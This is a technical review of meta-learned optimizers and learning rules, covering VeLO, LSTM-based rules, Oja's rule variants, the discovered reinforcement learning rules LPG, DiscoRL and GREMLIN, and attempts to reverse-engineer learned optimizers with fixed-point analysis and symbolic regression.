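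One genome (the parameters of a learned update rule) was meta-trained on MNIST digits shrunk to 10×10 pixels, with inner runs of up to 50 steps. It was then used to train networks on full-size digits, handwritten letters and Fashion-MNIST. Early in training it was much faster than SGD, but SGD caught up after about 100 steps and kept improving. The genome had not been optimized for progress beyond 50 steps.

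Genomes learned on two-layer networks diverged when used to train a four-layer network, while genomes learned on four-layer networks could train both shallower networks and one with ten layers. An evolution strategy could also find a working genome without gradients in the outer loop. A network with one hidden layer of 512 units, trained with this genome, reached 84% accuracy on 14×14 digits after 15 batches of 128 images.

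Kirsch and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Meta Learning Backpropagation And Improving It*, replaced every weight with a tiny LSTM. The LSTMs share the same 2,400 or so parameters, but each has its own memory. They pass messages forwards and backwards, and the network learns by changing these memories, about 257,000 numbers in all. The network receives the derivative of the loss with respect to its predictions, but no other gradients.

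In a first experiment, the LSTMs learned to imitate backpropagation by copying the outputs, backward errors and weight changes of an ordinary network learning MNIST. They then trained networks on their own, reaching 90% accuracy on MNIST without a hidden layer and 87% with a hidden layer of 32 units. On Fashion-MNIST, which was not part of the imitation training, they reached 80% and 76%. Ordinary gradient descent did better, and small copying errors may have built up in the deeper network.

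In a second experiment, an evolution strategy searched for a rule from scratch, scoring each candidate on how well it classified 500 digits presented one at a time. The resulting rule at first learned faster than online gradient descent with Adam on both MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, but its final performance on Fashion-MNIST was slightly worse. The network had no hidden layer, so the search did not have to find a way to assign credit to hidden units, which is the problem backpropagation solves.

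### Combining an error signal with Oja's rule

Recent work has tested what local terms can add to an explicit error signal. Shervani-Tabar, Mirhoseini and Rosenbaum (2025), in *Oja's plasticity rule overcomes challenges of training neural networks under biological constraints*, first added Oja's rule to ordinary backpropagation and trained on 5,000 MNIST digits, one at a time. The combination did slightly worse than backpropagation alone in a five-layer network but much better in a ten-layer one, whose layers shrank from 100 units to 20.

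Oja's rule seems to help by preserving information through the network. When input images were reconstructed from the last hidden layer, a 2 sometimes came out as something like a 6 with backpropagation alone, while adding Oja's rule kept the digits recognizable. Adding it also spread the variation in activity more evenly over different directions. Implicit bias refers to this kind of difference in solutions, but the two ten-layer networks also differed in accuracy, so the difference may partly reflect how well each had learned.

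They then meta-learned a rule in which errors travel backwards through separate weights that have their own local learning rule. The rule has seven coefficients, one of which controls an Oja term. The tasks used five classes from EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, with 20 images per class. After these 100 images, five-layer networks trained with the learned rule were more accurate than those trained with backpropagation.

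The learned rule beat backpropagation when both methods processed one image at a time, without the batch normalization, momentum or Adam that usually help backpropagation. The search started with a positive coefficient on the error term and zero on the others, so it improved an error-driven rule rather than discovering one. Researchers still dispute how local the resulting rule is. Oja's rule for a single neuron uses only that neuron's inputs, output and weights, but the version used here for a layer also uses the outputs of neighbouring neurons. Shervani-Tabar and colleagues accept that a brain would therefore need extra connections to implement it.

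### Local rules written as formulas

Perin, Anselmi and Deny (2026), in *A method to automatically discover symbolic local learning rules*, searched for rules that people can read. Their method gives each layer a local loss, a weighted sum of simple products of nearby inputs, weights and outputs. The layer follows the gradient of this loss. The outer loop learns the sum's coefficients by differentiating through runs of up to 500 steps.

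In the main version, a layer's loss can include quantities from that layer and the next one. For the three-layer networks they tested, this means that the last two layers can use the true loss but the first layer can't. The networks had 16, 16 and 5 units and classified digits from only the middle row of pixels in each image, 28 numbers in total. The search used the digits 0 to 4, and these are the results on the digits 5 to 9:

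| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Backpropagation in all layers | 71% |
| Backpropagation, first layer fixed to principal components | 68% |
| Learned local rules | 67% |
| Backpropagation, first layer fixed to independent components | 65% |
| Backpropagation, first layer fixed at random weights | 63% |

The learned rule seems to do something useful in the first layer, given the gain from 63% to 67%. But setting that layer to the principal components of the data, which known Hebbian rules can find, worked slightly better.

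The formulas are fairly easy to interpret. The losses for the last two layers contain the network's score for the right label, which is the main part of the true loss. The first layer's loss contains terms that increase its outputs, terms that limit them, and terms involving the second layer's activity. Perin and colleagues suggest that this last group may partly replace the backward signal of backpropagation. When they doubled the width of the first layer to 32 units, the rules still worked to some extent, but less well and less stably.

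### Do these rules converge on gradient descent?

Sandler and colleagues tested whether their rule could be gradient descent on some unknown loss. If it were, the updates would have to satisfy

$$\frac{\partial\,\Delta w_i}{\partial w_j} = \frac{\partial\,\Delta w_j}{\partial w_i}$$

for every pair of weights, because both sides would be the same second derivative of that loss, multiplied by the same constant. They computed both sides for a network with two inputs and 20 hidden units that was learning simple logical functions. The differences were much larger than the numerical error, so the rule is not plain gradient descent on any loss.

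The result of this test is weak evidence about whether a rule is useful or even whether it resembles gradient descent. Hebb's rule passes, because $\eta\,xy$ is the step that increases $\tfrac12 y^2$ fastest, yet following it makes the weights grow without bound. Oja's rule fails, since with weights $(1,0)$, inputs $(1,2)$ and $\eta=0.1$, the two sides are $-0.2$ and $0.2$. But whenever the weights have length one, its update is in the direction that most steeply reduces the error in reconstructing the inputs from the output.

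Gradient descent fails the test if the weights have different learning rates. In the two-weight example, learning rates of 0.1 and 0.2 make the two sides $-0.2$ and $-0.4$. Training from zero still reduces the loss at every step, but it ends at about $(0.56,\,2.22)$ instead of $(1,2)$. Adam also gives each weight its own effective learning rate, so failing the test does not distinguish a rule from common optimizers. Sandler and colleagues acknowledge that their rule could still be gradient descent under a different measure of distance between weights.

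Kirsch and Schmidhuber instead compared behaviour by showing their from-scratch rule 20 digits, with two examples of each digit in a row. It usually got the first example wrong and the second one right with high confidence. SGD with Adam couldn't do this at any learning rate they tried, since it either learned much more slowly or forgot earlier digits. The rule therefore seems to store quick associations between images and labels. Without a hidden layer, the gradient is just the output error times the input, and every LSTM had access to both. The search still found a different rule, probably because its score rewarded getting the first few hundred images right.

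The rule of Metz and colleagues provides indirect evidence that a learned rule can work without following a gradient. It could train networks whose neurons output only 0 or 1, and the trained networks performed twice as well as networks with random weights. The output of such a neuron is a step function, whose slope is zero almost everywhere, so backpropagation gives no useful gradient and the rule wasn't following the true gradient of a loss at the output.

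Perin and colleagues report the clearest failure to find backpropagation. In one version of their search, every layer could use quantities from all later layers, so giving each layer the true loss would have reproduced backpropagation exactly. The search did not find this solution, and its rules did worse than those limited to neighbouring layers. Because backpropagation would have scored better, this result is evidence that such searches are hard rather than that backpropagation is a poor solution.

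When learned rules resembled backpropagation, researchers had usually steered the search towards it. Kirsch and Schmidhuber's LSTMs copied it directly. The simplest version of Sandler and colleagues' method often performed best, but only when the search started from backpropagation. The last two layers in Perin and colleagues' experiment came to use the true loss on their own, but it was already one of the available terms. AutoML-Zero had similar help in partly rediscovering backpropagation.

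These studies therefore give little support to the idea that local rules naturally converge on gradient descent. They don't refute it either, because several of the rules that differed from gradient descent performed worse than it after enough training. A search that used longer training runs and deeper networks might find rules closer to gradient descent. A better test would run such a search from random coefficients and measure the angle between each update and the true gradient.

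## How do discovered reinforcement learning rules differ from designed ones?

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment and receives rewards, such as points in a game. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and training adjusts the policy to increase the agent's total reward. A reward can arrive long after the action that earned it, so most designed methods also train a value function, which predicts the total future reward from each state, with rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ for each step of delay.

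Suppose an agent values states A and B at 5 each, and moving from A to B earns a reward of 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the new target for A is $1 + 0.9\times5 = 5.5$. Using one prediction in the target for another is called bootstrapping. The move was 0.5 better than expected, so the method makes that action more likely. If the policy chose between two equally likely actions at A, one gradient step with a learning rate of 1 raises the probability of the chosen action from 50% to 62%.

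In designed methods, people decided what the agent should predict and how the predictions should change the policy. In the discovered rules described here, a search decides some or all of this. An ordinary optimizer, usually Adam, still applies the gradient, so its implicit bias remains part of the system. (The reinforcement learning tests of VeLO and Celo2 had the opposite arrangement, with a learned optimizer and designed targets.)

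### Learned Policy Gradient

Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, meta-trained a rule called Learned Policy Gradient (LPG). Besides a policy, the agent outputs 30 numbers for each state, and nobody specifies what they should mean. The rule is an LSTM that reads 20 steps of experience backwards, so later events can affect the targets for earlier ones. At each step it receives the reward, whether the episode ended, $\gamma$, the probability of the action taken, and the agent's predictions for the current and next states. It returns a number $\hat\pi$ and a target $\hat y$ for the agent's prediction $y$. The agent's weights $\theta$ then change by

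$$\Delta\theta \propto \mathbb{E}\bigl[\hat\pi\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s) - \alpha_y\,\nabla_\theta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(y_\theta(s)\,\|\,\hat y)\bigr].$$

The first term makes action $a$ more likely if $\hat\pi$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. In the example above, a designed method would set $\hat\pi$ to 0.5. The second term moves the prediction towards its target. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures the difference between them, and $\alpha_y$ sets the term's weight. LPG never receives the agent's observations or the identity of its actions, so one rule can train agents for games with different screens and controls.

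The outer loop used 15 toy environments: grid worlds with objects in fixed or random places, and chains of up to 50 steps in which the first action determines the final reward. It trained 960 agents in parallel for about ten billion steps in total, which took a day on a 16-core TPU.

The meta-objective also included a bonus for rules that kept the agents' policies and predictions from becoming too deterministic. Designed methods often put a similar bonus in the agent's own loss, where a user can adjust it. With LPG, the preference becomes part of the rule's weights and passes to every agent the rule trains. Oh and colleagues chose this bias during meta-training but did not measure how strongly the final agents show it.

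LPG beat A2C, a standard method with a value function, on most of the training environments. Oh and colleagues then tested it on 57 Atari games. Its agents outperformed humans on 14 of them, which is surprising for a rule meta-trained on toy problems, but LPG did worse than A2C overall. It beat A2C on Tutankham, learned slowly on Breakout and settled too early on a poor policy in Yars' Revenge. Atari was not entirely unseen, since Oh and colleagues had used Breakout and Boxing to select the rule and its settings. They also added a hand-designed baseline term that slightly improved the Atari results. LPG reached superhuman scores on more games when it was meta-trained on more toy environments, and the delayed-reward chains helped most.

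### Do LPG's predictions act as values?

To find out what the 30 numbers in each prediction meant, Oh and colleagues froze a policy in a grid world and let LPG update only the predictions. Some of the numbers became large near rewards and then spread to neighbouring states, much as values do. They then trained a small network to recover the true values from the predictions. On new grid worlds, this network was almost as accurate as standard value learning at the original discount factor of 0.995. It could also recover values for discount factors down to 0.9, which a single value estimate could not do. Predictions that started from different random numbers ended up almost the same, though no theorem guarantees this.

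A separate network can recover information from LPG's predictions that the rule doesn't use. LPG compresses each prediction's 30 numbers into one before it enters the LSTM, so the rule can't use separate values for several horizons from a single state's prediction. A variant that received a standard value function and learned only how to update the policy did much worse than LPG on the training environments, which is better evidence that the predictions matter. LPG's predictions therefore seem to be a useful alternative to values in those environments, but these analyses don't show what the predictions mean on Atari.

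### DiscoRL

DiscoRL, published in *Nature* in 2025, applies the same idea at a much larger scale. The project's web page, *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025), describes a "meta-network" that defines the loss for an agent's policy and predictions. The meta-network starts with random weights. Many agents learn from it in parallel, each in its own environment, and the outer loop improves it by differentiating through their updates.

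Disco57 was discovered on the 57 Atari games. Disco103 was discovered on those games plus two harder collections, ProcGen and DMLab-30, for a total of 103 environments. *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) reports that Disco57 reached its best version after about 34 billion steps and that Disco103 used 2,048 TPU cores for 60 hours. The Disco103 run took 320 times as many core-hours as LPG, on a newer type of chip.

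Oh and colleagues tested Disco57 on ProcGen and DMLab-30 before adding them to the training set. They also tested both Disco57 and the rule trained on the larger set on Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban. They report that DiscoRL matched or beat the best existing methods on several benchmarks, and that it improved with more varied and complex training environments. It also worked for agents with many more parameters than those in meta-training.

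In an analysis of DiscoRL, the discovered predictions contained information about events in the moderately near future, such as large rewards and how undecided the policy will be. They therefore differ in content from a value function, which adds all future rewards into one number and does not represent the policy's indecision. However, Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, notes that this analysis covered Disco57 and not Disco103, the rule that others have since tested. DiscoRL also keeps more designed components than LPG did. As Luo describes it, a Disco103 agent still has a conventional value estimate alongside its predictions with no predefined meaning.

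### What Disco103 carries over from earlier training

Disco103 has a recurrent memory that lasts for an agent's whole training run. Luo tested what this memory does by multiplying the rewards in Catch, a simple ball-catching game, by different constants, with and without resetting the memory to zero after every update. With the memory intact, agents achieved at least 80% of the possible improvement over random play for multipliers from 0.001 to 1,000. When the memory was reset, they reached that level only for multipliers of 1 and above. The memory therefore helps agents learn from small rewards, at least in Catch. In a small version of Breakout, resetting it did not narrow the range of usable multipliers.

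Luo also reversed the controls in Catch partway through training. Disco103 seemed to recover much better than DQN, a designed method that learns the values of actions from stored experience. But when both could store the same amount of experience, DQN was slightly ahead, and clearing that experience at the reversal increased its lead. Disco103's apparent adaptability came from how the two systems stored data, so a difference between agents is weak evidence about their learning rules unless the rest of their systems match.

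### Learning with a partner

Designed and discovered rules can also differ in how closely an agent's habits fit the partner it trained with. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (Luo and Li, 2026) compares Disco103 with MAPPO, a multi-agent version of the standard method PPO. One of the tasks was Overcooked, in which two agents share a small kitchen and earn points by delivering soup. After training, each agent played with its own partner and with ten unfamiliar ones.

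| | Disco103 | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|
| Score with its own partner | 2.81 | 18.49 |
| Score with unfamiliar partners, before training | 13.34 | 12.80 |
| Score with unfamiliar partners, after training | 9.96 | 2.99 |
| Time spent colliding or blocked with unfamiliar partners, after training | 12.8% | 28.1% |

Luo and Li conclude that MAPPO makes agents follow rigid conventions, while Disco103 keeps their behaviour flexible. Their results are poor evidence for the claim about Disco103. MAPPO's agents do seem to have learned routines that obstruct other partners, but Disco103's agents barely learned the cooking task, and both groups did worse with unfamiliar partners than untrained agents did. About 95% of Disco103's score with unfamiliar partners came from two of the ten partners, which were scripts that could cook by themselves, so an agent could do well on this test by staying out of the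 way.

A better comparison uses agents that work equally well with their own partners. Agents trained with Disco103 and MAPPO were roughly equal in this respect in a task where two simulated agents fly through wind and one can shelter the other. Training improved the teams' scores by 1.45 with Disco103 and 1.46 with MAPPO, but scores with unfamiliar partners improved by 0.80 with Disco103 and 0.25 with MAPPO. This supports Luo and Li's view, although in another set of runs Disco103's advantage with unfamiliar partners was about half as large and its 95% interval included zero.

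Results on a navigation task suggest the opposite. Each agent had to reach its own goal, and after about a million steps Disco103 had a slightly higher average reward than MAPPO. But it completed the task in only 68% of episodes with its own partner and 46% with unfamiliar ones, compared with about 95% for MAPPO in both cases. Luo and Li suggest that Disco103's agents settled for compromises that brought them near their goals but not to them. If so, those compromises depended on the partner. When the partner learned from a separate copy of the environment, completion with unfamiliar partners rose to 56%.

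In the wind task, this separation had the opposite effect. Disco103's final team score was 0.70 lower when the partner learned from separate experience, whereas MAPPO's was 0.04 higher. A PPO agent trained with OPEN, a learned optimizer, scored 0.17 lower. Luo and Li attribute Disco103's dependence on a shared learning process to the physical link between the agents. However, when they switched off the sheltering effect, about 60% of the largest gap in Disco103's average score over training remained, so the link can't be the whole explanation.

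They also suggest that Disco103's predictions become uninformative because a learning partner keeps changing the environment. As evidence, they report that the entropy of a 600-category prediction stayed at 8.485 nats, which they call the maximum. But the maximum for 600 categories is $\ln 600 \approx 6.40$ nats, so the figure is either wrong or measures something else.

Disco103 can give agents partner-specific habits, but it is unclear whether it does so more than MAPPO. Luo and Li acknowledge that the two systems differ in more than their learning rules, including in how they store experience, a difference that had reversed the comparison in Catch. All the partners were artificial, so the tests provide little evidence about working with people.

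### A rule from randomly generated games

DiscoRL's training environments were games that people had designed. Gaspard's GREMLIN instead meta-trains a rule on games made from random neural networks. A game's state is 32 numbers. One random network computes the next state from the current state and one of four actions. A second random network determines the preferred action in each state, and the agent loses half a point whenever it takes any other action. A third scores the next state. Every episode lasts 128 steps.

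Gaspard kept games only if two DQN-style agents could beat simple tactics such as repeating one action, then chose 16 for meta-training. The rule started from random weights and trained for 225 million steps, about 150 times fewer than Disco57. Agents trained with GREMLIN nearly matched DQN on these games and on four others from the same generator. Gaspard also trained new agents for four million steps on six human-designed games and reports these average scores over five agents:

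| Game | Rule before meta-training | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

GREMLIN outperformed its untrained version on all 26 games, so meta-training on random games can improve a rule in ways that transfer. It scored below DQN on all six human-designed games. The comparison slightly favours DQN, because its agents always took their highest-valued action in the final test, while the other agents sampled actions from their policies. Disco103 beat DQN only on Qbert and Seaquest. Both games were in Disco103's meta-training set, but there the inputs were images rather than the console's memory contents used here.

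GREMLIN's training games gave feedback at every step, which could produce a rule that favours immediate reward. Its agents' slow start on Acrobot fits this idea, because the task requires building momentum before a two-part pendulum can swing up to a target height. After 500,000 steps the agents almost always failed, but four of the five had learned to reach the target by four million. Gaspard also considers too little meta-training a possible explanation. Results also varied widely between agents. On Space Invaders, three scored between 271 and 284, while the other two scored 19 and 34, well below the average for the untrained rule.

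GREMLIN comes from a single meta-training run. Gaspard did not train a second rule on different games and compare the two, which would be the most direct way to find out whether a rule's training environments shape the behaviour of the agents it trains.

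## Can a learned rule be read from the inside?

Lion is a few lines of code that anyone can read, but a learned optimizer is a list of trained numbers, and inspecting them one by one reveals very little. Researchers have instead studied how an optimizer's memory changes from step to step, measured its updates, or fitted formulas to its outputs.

### Finding momentum in a recurrent network

Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues (2020), in *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms*, analysed recurrent optimizers that handle each weight separately and receive only its gradient. For every weight $w$, such an optimizer keeps a memory $h$, which is a list of numbers. A network $F$ updates the memory, and a fixed vector $r$ converts it into a weight change:

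$$h_{t+1} = F(h_t,\,g_t), \qquad w_{t+1} = w_t + r\cdot h_{t+1}.$$

Momentum has this form too, with a single number as its memory. The analysis has three steps:

1. Hold the gradient at zero and search numerically for fixed points, which are memory states that $F$ leaves almost unchanged.
2. Near a fixed point, replace $F$ with its best linear approximation. The coefficients on the memory form a matrix.
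3. Find the matrix's eigenvectors, the directions that it only stretches or shrinks, and their eigenvalues, the factors by which it does so.

The eigenvalues are the momentum settings. A memory of two numbers, $a$ and $b$, is enough to see why:

$$\begin{aligned} a_{t+1} &= 0.7\,a_t + 0.2\,b_t + g_t,\\ b_{t+1} &= 0.2\,a_t + 0.7\,b_t. \end{aligned}$$

If we add the two lines and write $s=a+b$, we get $s_{t+1} = 0.9\,s_t + g_t$, even though 0.9 appears in neither line. The matrix turns $(1,1)$ into $(0.9,\,0.9)$, so 0.9 is one of its eigenvalues. If the optimizer changes the weight by $-\eta s$, it is exactly momentum with a coefficient of 0.9, and the effect of a single gradient takes about seven steps to halve.

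Subtracting the lines gives a second momentum, $d_{t+1} = 0.5\,d_t + g_t$ with $d=a-b$, in which the contribution of each past gradient halves at every step. This momentum has no effect if the weight change depends only on $s$. If the weight change depends only on $a$, which is $(s+d)/2$, the optimizer averages the two momentums. An eigenvalue is therefore informative only together with the learning rate for its direction, which depends on how strongly the gradient enters that direction and how strongly $r$ reads it out. Maheswaranathan and colleagues computed both the eigenvalues and these learning rates.

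Their clearest case is an optimizer that they meta-trained on linear regression until it performed as well as tuned momentum. One eigenvalue stood apart from the rest, and it and its learning rate matched the best momentum settings for these problems, which can be worked out analytically. When they ran the optimizer with only the part of its memory along this direction, it behaved almost exactly like the full optimizer. This test is much stronger evidence than the matching values alone. With more meta-training, the optimizer began to outperform momentum, so momentum no longer fully explained its behavior.

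### Mechanisms on four small tasks

Maheswaranathan and colleagues meta-trained optimizers separately on four tasks and analysed the best one for each:

- Random linear regression problems.
- The Rosenbrock function, a standard test with two variables and a curved valley.
- A network with 8,577 parameters that separates two interleaved crescents of points ("two moons").
- A convolutional network with 82,250 parameters that classifies MNIST digits.

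Each learned optimizer had a lower average training loss than momentum, Adam and RMSProp, which divides each gradient by a running measure of its size. Those three methods were each tuned over 2,500 settings per task. On linear regression, however, momentum was still lowering the loss late in training.

To see what an optimizer was doing, they plotted the weight change against the gradient for a given state of the memory. Gradient descent gives a straight line whose steepness is the learning rate. The learned optimizers' curves showed several departures from this:

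| Mechanism | What happens to the curve | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Momentum | The whole curve shifts up or down | All four tasks |
| Gradient clipping | It flattens for large gradients | Hardly used in linear regression, strong on Rosenbrock |
| Learning-rate schedule | Its steepness changes over time, even with zero gradients | Linear regression and MNIST |
| Learning-rate adaptation | It gets shallower when gradients are large | All four tasks |
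| Different rates by layer | Its steepness differs between layers, and between weights and biases | MNIST only |

The schedule comes from the memory, which starts away from its fixed point and drifts towards it without any input. The drift is in directions that have no effect through $r$, so the weight stays still while the learning rate changes. On both tasks the learning rate first rose and then fell, as in hand-designed warm-up and decay schedules.

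The learned optimizer adapts its learning rate with an effect similar to RMSProp's, but through a different mechanism. When Maheswaranathan and colleagues held the gradient at various nonzero values, the optimizer's memory had a different fixed point for each value, and on three tasks these points formed an S-shaped curve. Several large gradients in a row pull the memory towards one end of the curve, where the learning rate is lower. The lowest rates roughly matched the best fixed rate for momentum. Maheswaranathan and colleagues suggest that momentum must always use a rate that is safe for large gradients, whereas the learned optimizer can use a higher rate when gradients are small.

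On the other tasks, the memory always settled at a single fixed point, but on MNIST it could settle anywhere along a line of them. Several eigenvectors contributed to momentum on MNIST, instead of one or two. The largest gradients also caused smaller steps than moderate ones did. This happened in optimizers meta-trained from several random seeds, and whether it helps is unknown.

The MNIST optimizer also used lower learning rates for biases than for weights, and higher rates in later layers. It had no input that identified the layer, so it may have relied on differences in gradient size. Maheswaranathan and colleagues stress that this evidence is correlational and acknowledge that they do not understand how the mechanisms work together. MNIST was the largest of the four tasks and the only one with noisy gradients, so the analysis may get harder as tasks become more realistic.

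### What VeLO looks like from outside

VeLO is harder to reverse-engineer because its LSTM keeps changing the small networks that compute the updates. The inputs that encode training progress also change, so researchers would probably have to repeat a fixed-point analysis for each stage of training. Metz and colleagues mostly studied VeLO's behaviour from outside and list reverse-engineering it as an open question.

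VeLO's step sizes on a small feedforward network, a convolutional network and a transformer differed by up to six orders of magnitude, even between tensors in the same model. None of the hand-designed optimizers examined showed this much variation. VeLO's steps are proportional to the magnitude of a tensor's entries, so a tensor whose entries start near zero takes tiny steps at first, which may explain some of the range.

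The step sizes also followed a schedule that nobody had programmed. They rose quickly, fell quickly, rose slowly for much of the run and fell again near the end. Warm-up and final decay are standard practice, but Metz and colleagues had not seen the slow rise before. VeLO also took smaller steps in wider transformers, as people usually do when they set step sizes by hand.

In VeLO runs with planned lengths from 1,000 to 10,000 steps, the loss dropped sharply just before the end each time. The loss can also plateau or rise earlier in a run, so a curve that looks like failure halfway through may be normal for VeLO. This makes loss curves less useful for monitoring.

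Two experiments give better evidence about causes because they changed VeLO's inputs. In one, VeLO received the validation loss instead of the training loss while training a network on CIFAR-10. Once the network began to overfit, VeLO took smaller steps and the overfitting seemed to slow, even though meta-training had not used validation loss. VeLO therefore responds to the loss it is given.

In the other experiment, they took a version of VeLO meta-trained on runs of at most 20,000 steps and ran it for up to 100,000. On some tasks the loss rose and fell unexpectedly. Training became stable when they combined the gradients from every ten steps into one, so that VeLO made only 10,000 updates. This suggests that the long horizon caused the instability, though combining gradients also makes them less noisy.

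In a two-dimensional plot of the outputs of VeLO's LSTM on about 100 tasks, outputs from similar tasks, and from similar points in training, were close together. VeLO therefore seems to use different strategies for different kinds of model, but the plot doesn't show what those strategies are.

More recent designs are easier to read in one respect. Moudgil and colleagues note that VeLO, Celo and Celo2 use roughly the same small feedforward network for each weight. That network receives running averages of the gradient. People chose the decay rates, which show how far back the averages reach without an eigenvalue calculation. It is harder to determine how the network combines the averages, especially in VeLO, where the network can change at every step. *Adaptive Learning Guided by Bias-Noise-Alignment Diagnostics* (2025) described learned optimizers as often relying on opaque internal states.

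### Symmetries and the shape of updates

Sobotka, Šimánek and Vašata, in *Investigation into the Training Dynamics of Learned Optimizers*, looked at updates rather than memory. They were interested in symmetries, changes to a network's weights that leave its outputs the same. For example, a hidden ReLU neuron might contribute $w_2\max(0,\,w_1x)$ to the output. Doubling $w_1$ and halving $w_2$ changes nothing, so the loss is flat in that direction and the gradient has no component along it. This requires

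$$w_1 g_1 = w_2 g_2 .$$

A gradient descent step satisfies the same equation, but other rules can violate it. Suppose the weights are $(1,2)$, the input is 1 and the correct output is 5. The gradient of half the squared error is $(-6,-3)$, so multiplying each weight by its gradient gives $-6$ in both cases. Sign descent changes both weights by the same amount, so multiplying each weight by its change gives products in the ratio 1:2.

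Sobotka and colleagues meta-trained an LSTM optimizer on MNIST classifiers with one hidden layer of 20 units. It generally deviated from the symmetry equations more than Adam or SGD, especially early in training. Lion's deviations grew more slowly than the LSTM's but eventually became larger. Penalizing such deviations during meta-training produced optimizers that trained networks much more slowly. The researchers take this as a sign that the freedom to break symmetries helps.

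That conclusion is slightly too strong. The penalty depended on the absolute deviation, which doubles when the update doubles, so an optimizer could reduce the penalty by taking smaller steps. The histograms show that the learned optimizer began with the largest steps of the four. Its meta-objective summed the losses over the run, which also rewards large early steps. Penalizing the deviation relative to the update's size would separate the two effects.

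A learning rule can also break a symmetry without changing what the network does. In the example, gradient descent with tiny steps ends at about $(1.93,\,2.59)$ and sign descent at about $(1.79,\,2.79)$. Both pairs multiply to 5, so the two neurons give the same output for every input. In a larger network, a different balance between layers can affect the rest of training, but we can't tell how from the deviation alone.

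Sobotka and colleagues also compared the noise in each optimizer's updates, or how much the update from one batch of data differs from the average. The learned optimizer's updates had fewer extreme deviations than the gradients it received, and mostly fewer than the updates of Adam or SGD. But its updates varied the most overall, perhaps partly because larger steps also vary more. Earlier theory suggests that extreme noise helps SGD reach wider minima, which some researchers associate with better generalization. If so, an optimizer that filters out such noise could favour narrower minima. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that developers consider this possibility, though they saw no generalization problem on MNIST.

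### Turning a network into a formula

A fitted formula would be easier to study than either eigenvalues or histograms. In *Symbolic Learning to Optimize*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2022) meta-trained a neural optimizer as usual and recorded its inputs and outputs while it trained other networks. They then used symbolic regression, an evolutionary search over formulas, to find a short expression that reproduced the outputs. This avoids the main difficulty of AutoML-Zero, because the search only has to imitate a rule that already works.

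For an LSTM optimizer meta-trained on small MNIST classifiers, one of the formulas was

$$\Delta w_t = 0.013\,e^{-0.835\,\operatorname{asinh}(t)}\Bigl[\operatorname{erfc}\Bigl(\sinh(g_t)+\sum_{i=0}^{19}c_i\tanh(g_{t-i})\Bigr)-1\Bigr].$$

The factor in front is a decaying step size that falls from about 0.0011 at step 10 to 0.00016 at step 100. The sum over the last 20 gradients resembles momentum, with coefficients $c_i$. The function erfc falls smoothly from 2 to 0, so the square bracket stays between $-1$ and 1, which acts as clipping. The LSTM received only gradients, so the dependence on $t$ probably reflects a schedule in its memory, like the ones Maheswaranathan and colleagues found.

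Zheng and colleagues measured the fit with $R^2$, the share of the variation in outputs that a formula explains. As a check, they applied the method to known optimizers. It recovered gradient descent exactly and momentum with an $R^2$ of 0.97. For Adam, $R^2$ was 0.89 and the formula contained asinh terms that Adam does not have. The formula for their best learned optimizer had an $R^2$ of 0.88, so some of its terms could also be spurious.

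They also ran the formulas in place of the original optimizers, on a larger network than the one used in meta-training. The average loss rose from 0.19 to 0.33 for one LSTM optimizer and from 0.08 to 0.09 for the best optimizer. Both differences were smaller than the variation between runs. The best optimizer also had the simplest formula, partly because it received hand-designed inputs similar to Adam's running averages.

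With its coefficients tuned on ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, the best formula trained that network to 95.40% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 95.31% for the best SGD setting. This is evidence that the formula is useful, but not that it accurately describes the original optimizer.

### What does a good fit prove?

A high $R^2$ can hide errors that matter for training, because it gives most weight to the largest updates. Suppose a rule moves a weight by 1 in each of the first 10 steps and by 0.01 in each of the next 990. A formula that gets the first 10 right and returns zero afterwards has an $R^2$ of 0.99. But the late steps add up to 9.9, so the formula misses almost half of the total movement. This problem could be severe for VeLO, whose steps vary widely in size.

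The direction of the error also matters. In the two-weight example, sign descent always moves along $(1,1)$ and the gradient points along $(1,2)$. The best approximation of a sign descent step by a multiple of the gradient captures 90% of the step's squared length. The two rules still reach different solutions, so the remaining 10% accounts for the entire difference between their implicit biases.

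In *Augmenting Supervised Learning by Meta-learning Unsupervised Local Rules*, Cheng, Lansdell and colleagues (2021) report a case in which a good fit failed. They trained Fashion-MNIST classifiers with backpropagation plus a learned plasticity rule. The rule was a small network that took a connection's weight and the activities $x$ and $y$ of the neurons before and after it, and returned a weight change. It was trained by backpropagation alongside the classifier. Across 100 pairs of classifiers and rules, adding the rule raised the median accuracy.

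They then averaged the 100 finished rules and found that a linear function of $y$ explained almost all of the variation in the average rule's output. The formula was roughly $\Delta w = 2y$, which strengthens the incoming connections of neurons that are already active. It does not contain the product $xy$ of Hebb's rule. When they used this formula in place of the learned rule, performance got worse instead of better. They offer three possible explanations:

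- The rule was useful while the classifier was learning and later turned into something that merely protected the finished weights. The formula describes only this late stage.
- Each of the 100 rules was useful and complicated, but their average was neither. For example, $y+y^2$ and $y-y^2$ average to $y$, although neither is linear.
- The best rule changes throughout training, so no fixed formula could replace it.

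They lean towards the first explanation but did not test it. Fitting a formula to each rule separately at several points in training would help distinguish the explanations. The small remainder the linear formula leaves out could also matter, as in the two-weight example. Whatever the cause, a formula needs to pass a replacement test before anyone treats it as an explanation of why a rule works.

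### From mechanism to solution

Even a correct account of a rule's mechanism may not determine which solutions the rule reaches. Take gradient clipping, which Maheswaranathan and colleagues found in their learned optimizers. In the two-weight example, suppose we use gradient descent with very small steps and cap the size of each gradient entry:

| Cap on each entry | End point | Output for the new input (3, 1) |
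|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 2) | 5 |
| 5 | (1.18, 1.91) | 5.44 |
| 1 | (1.57, 1.72) | 6.42 |

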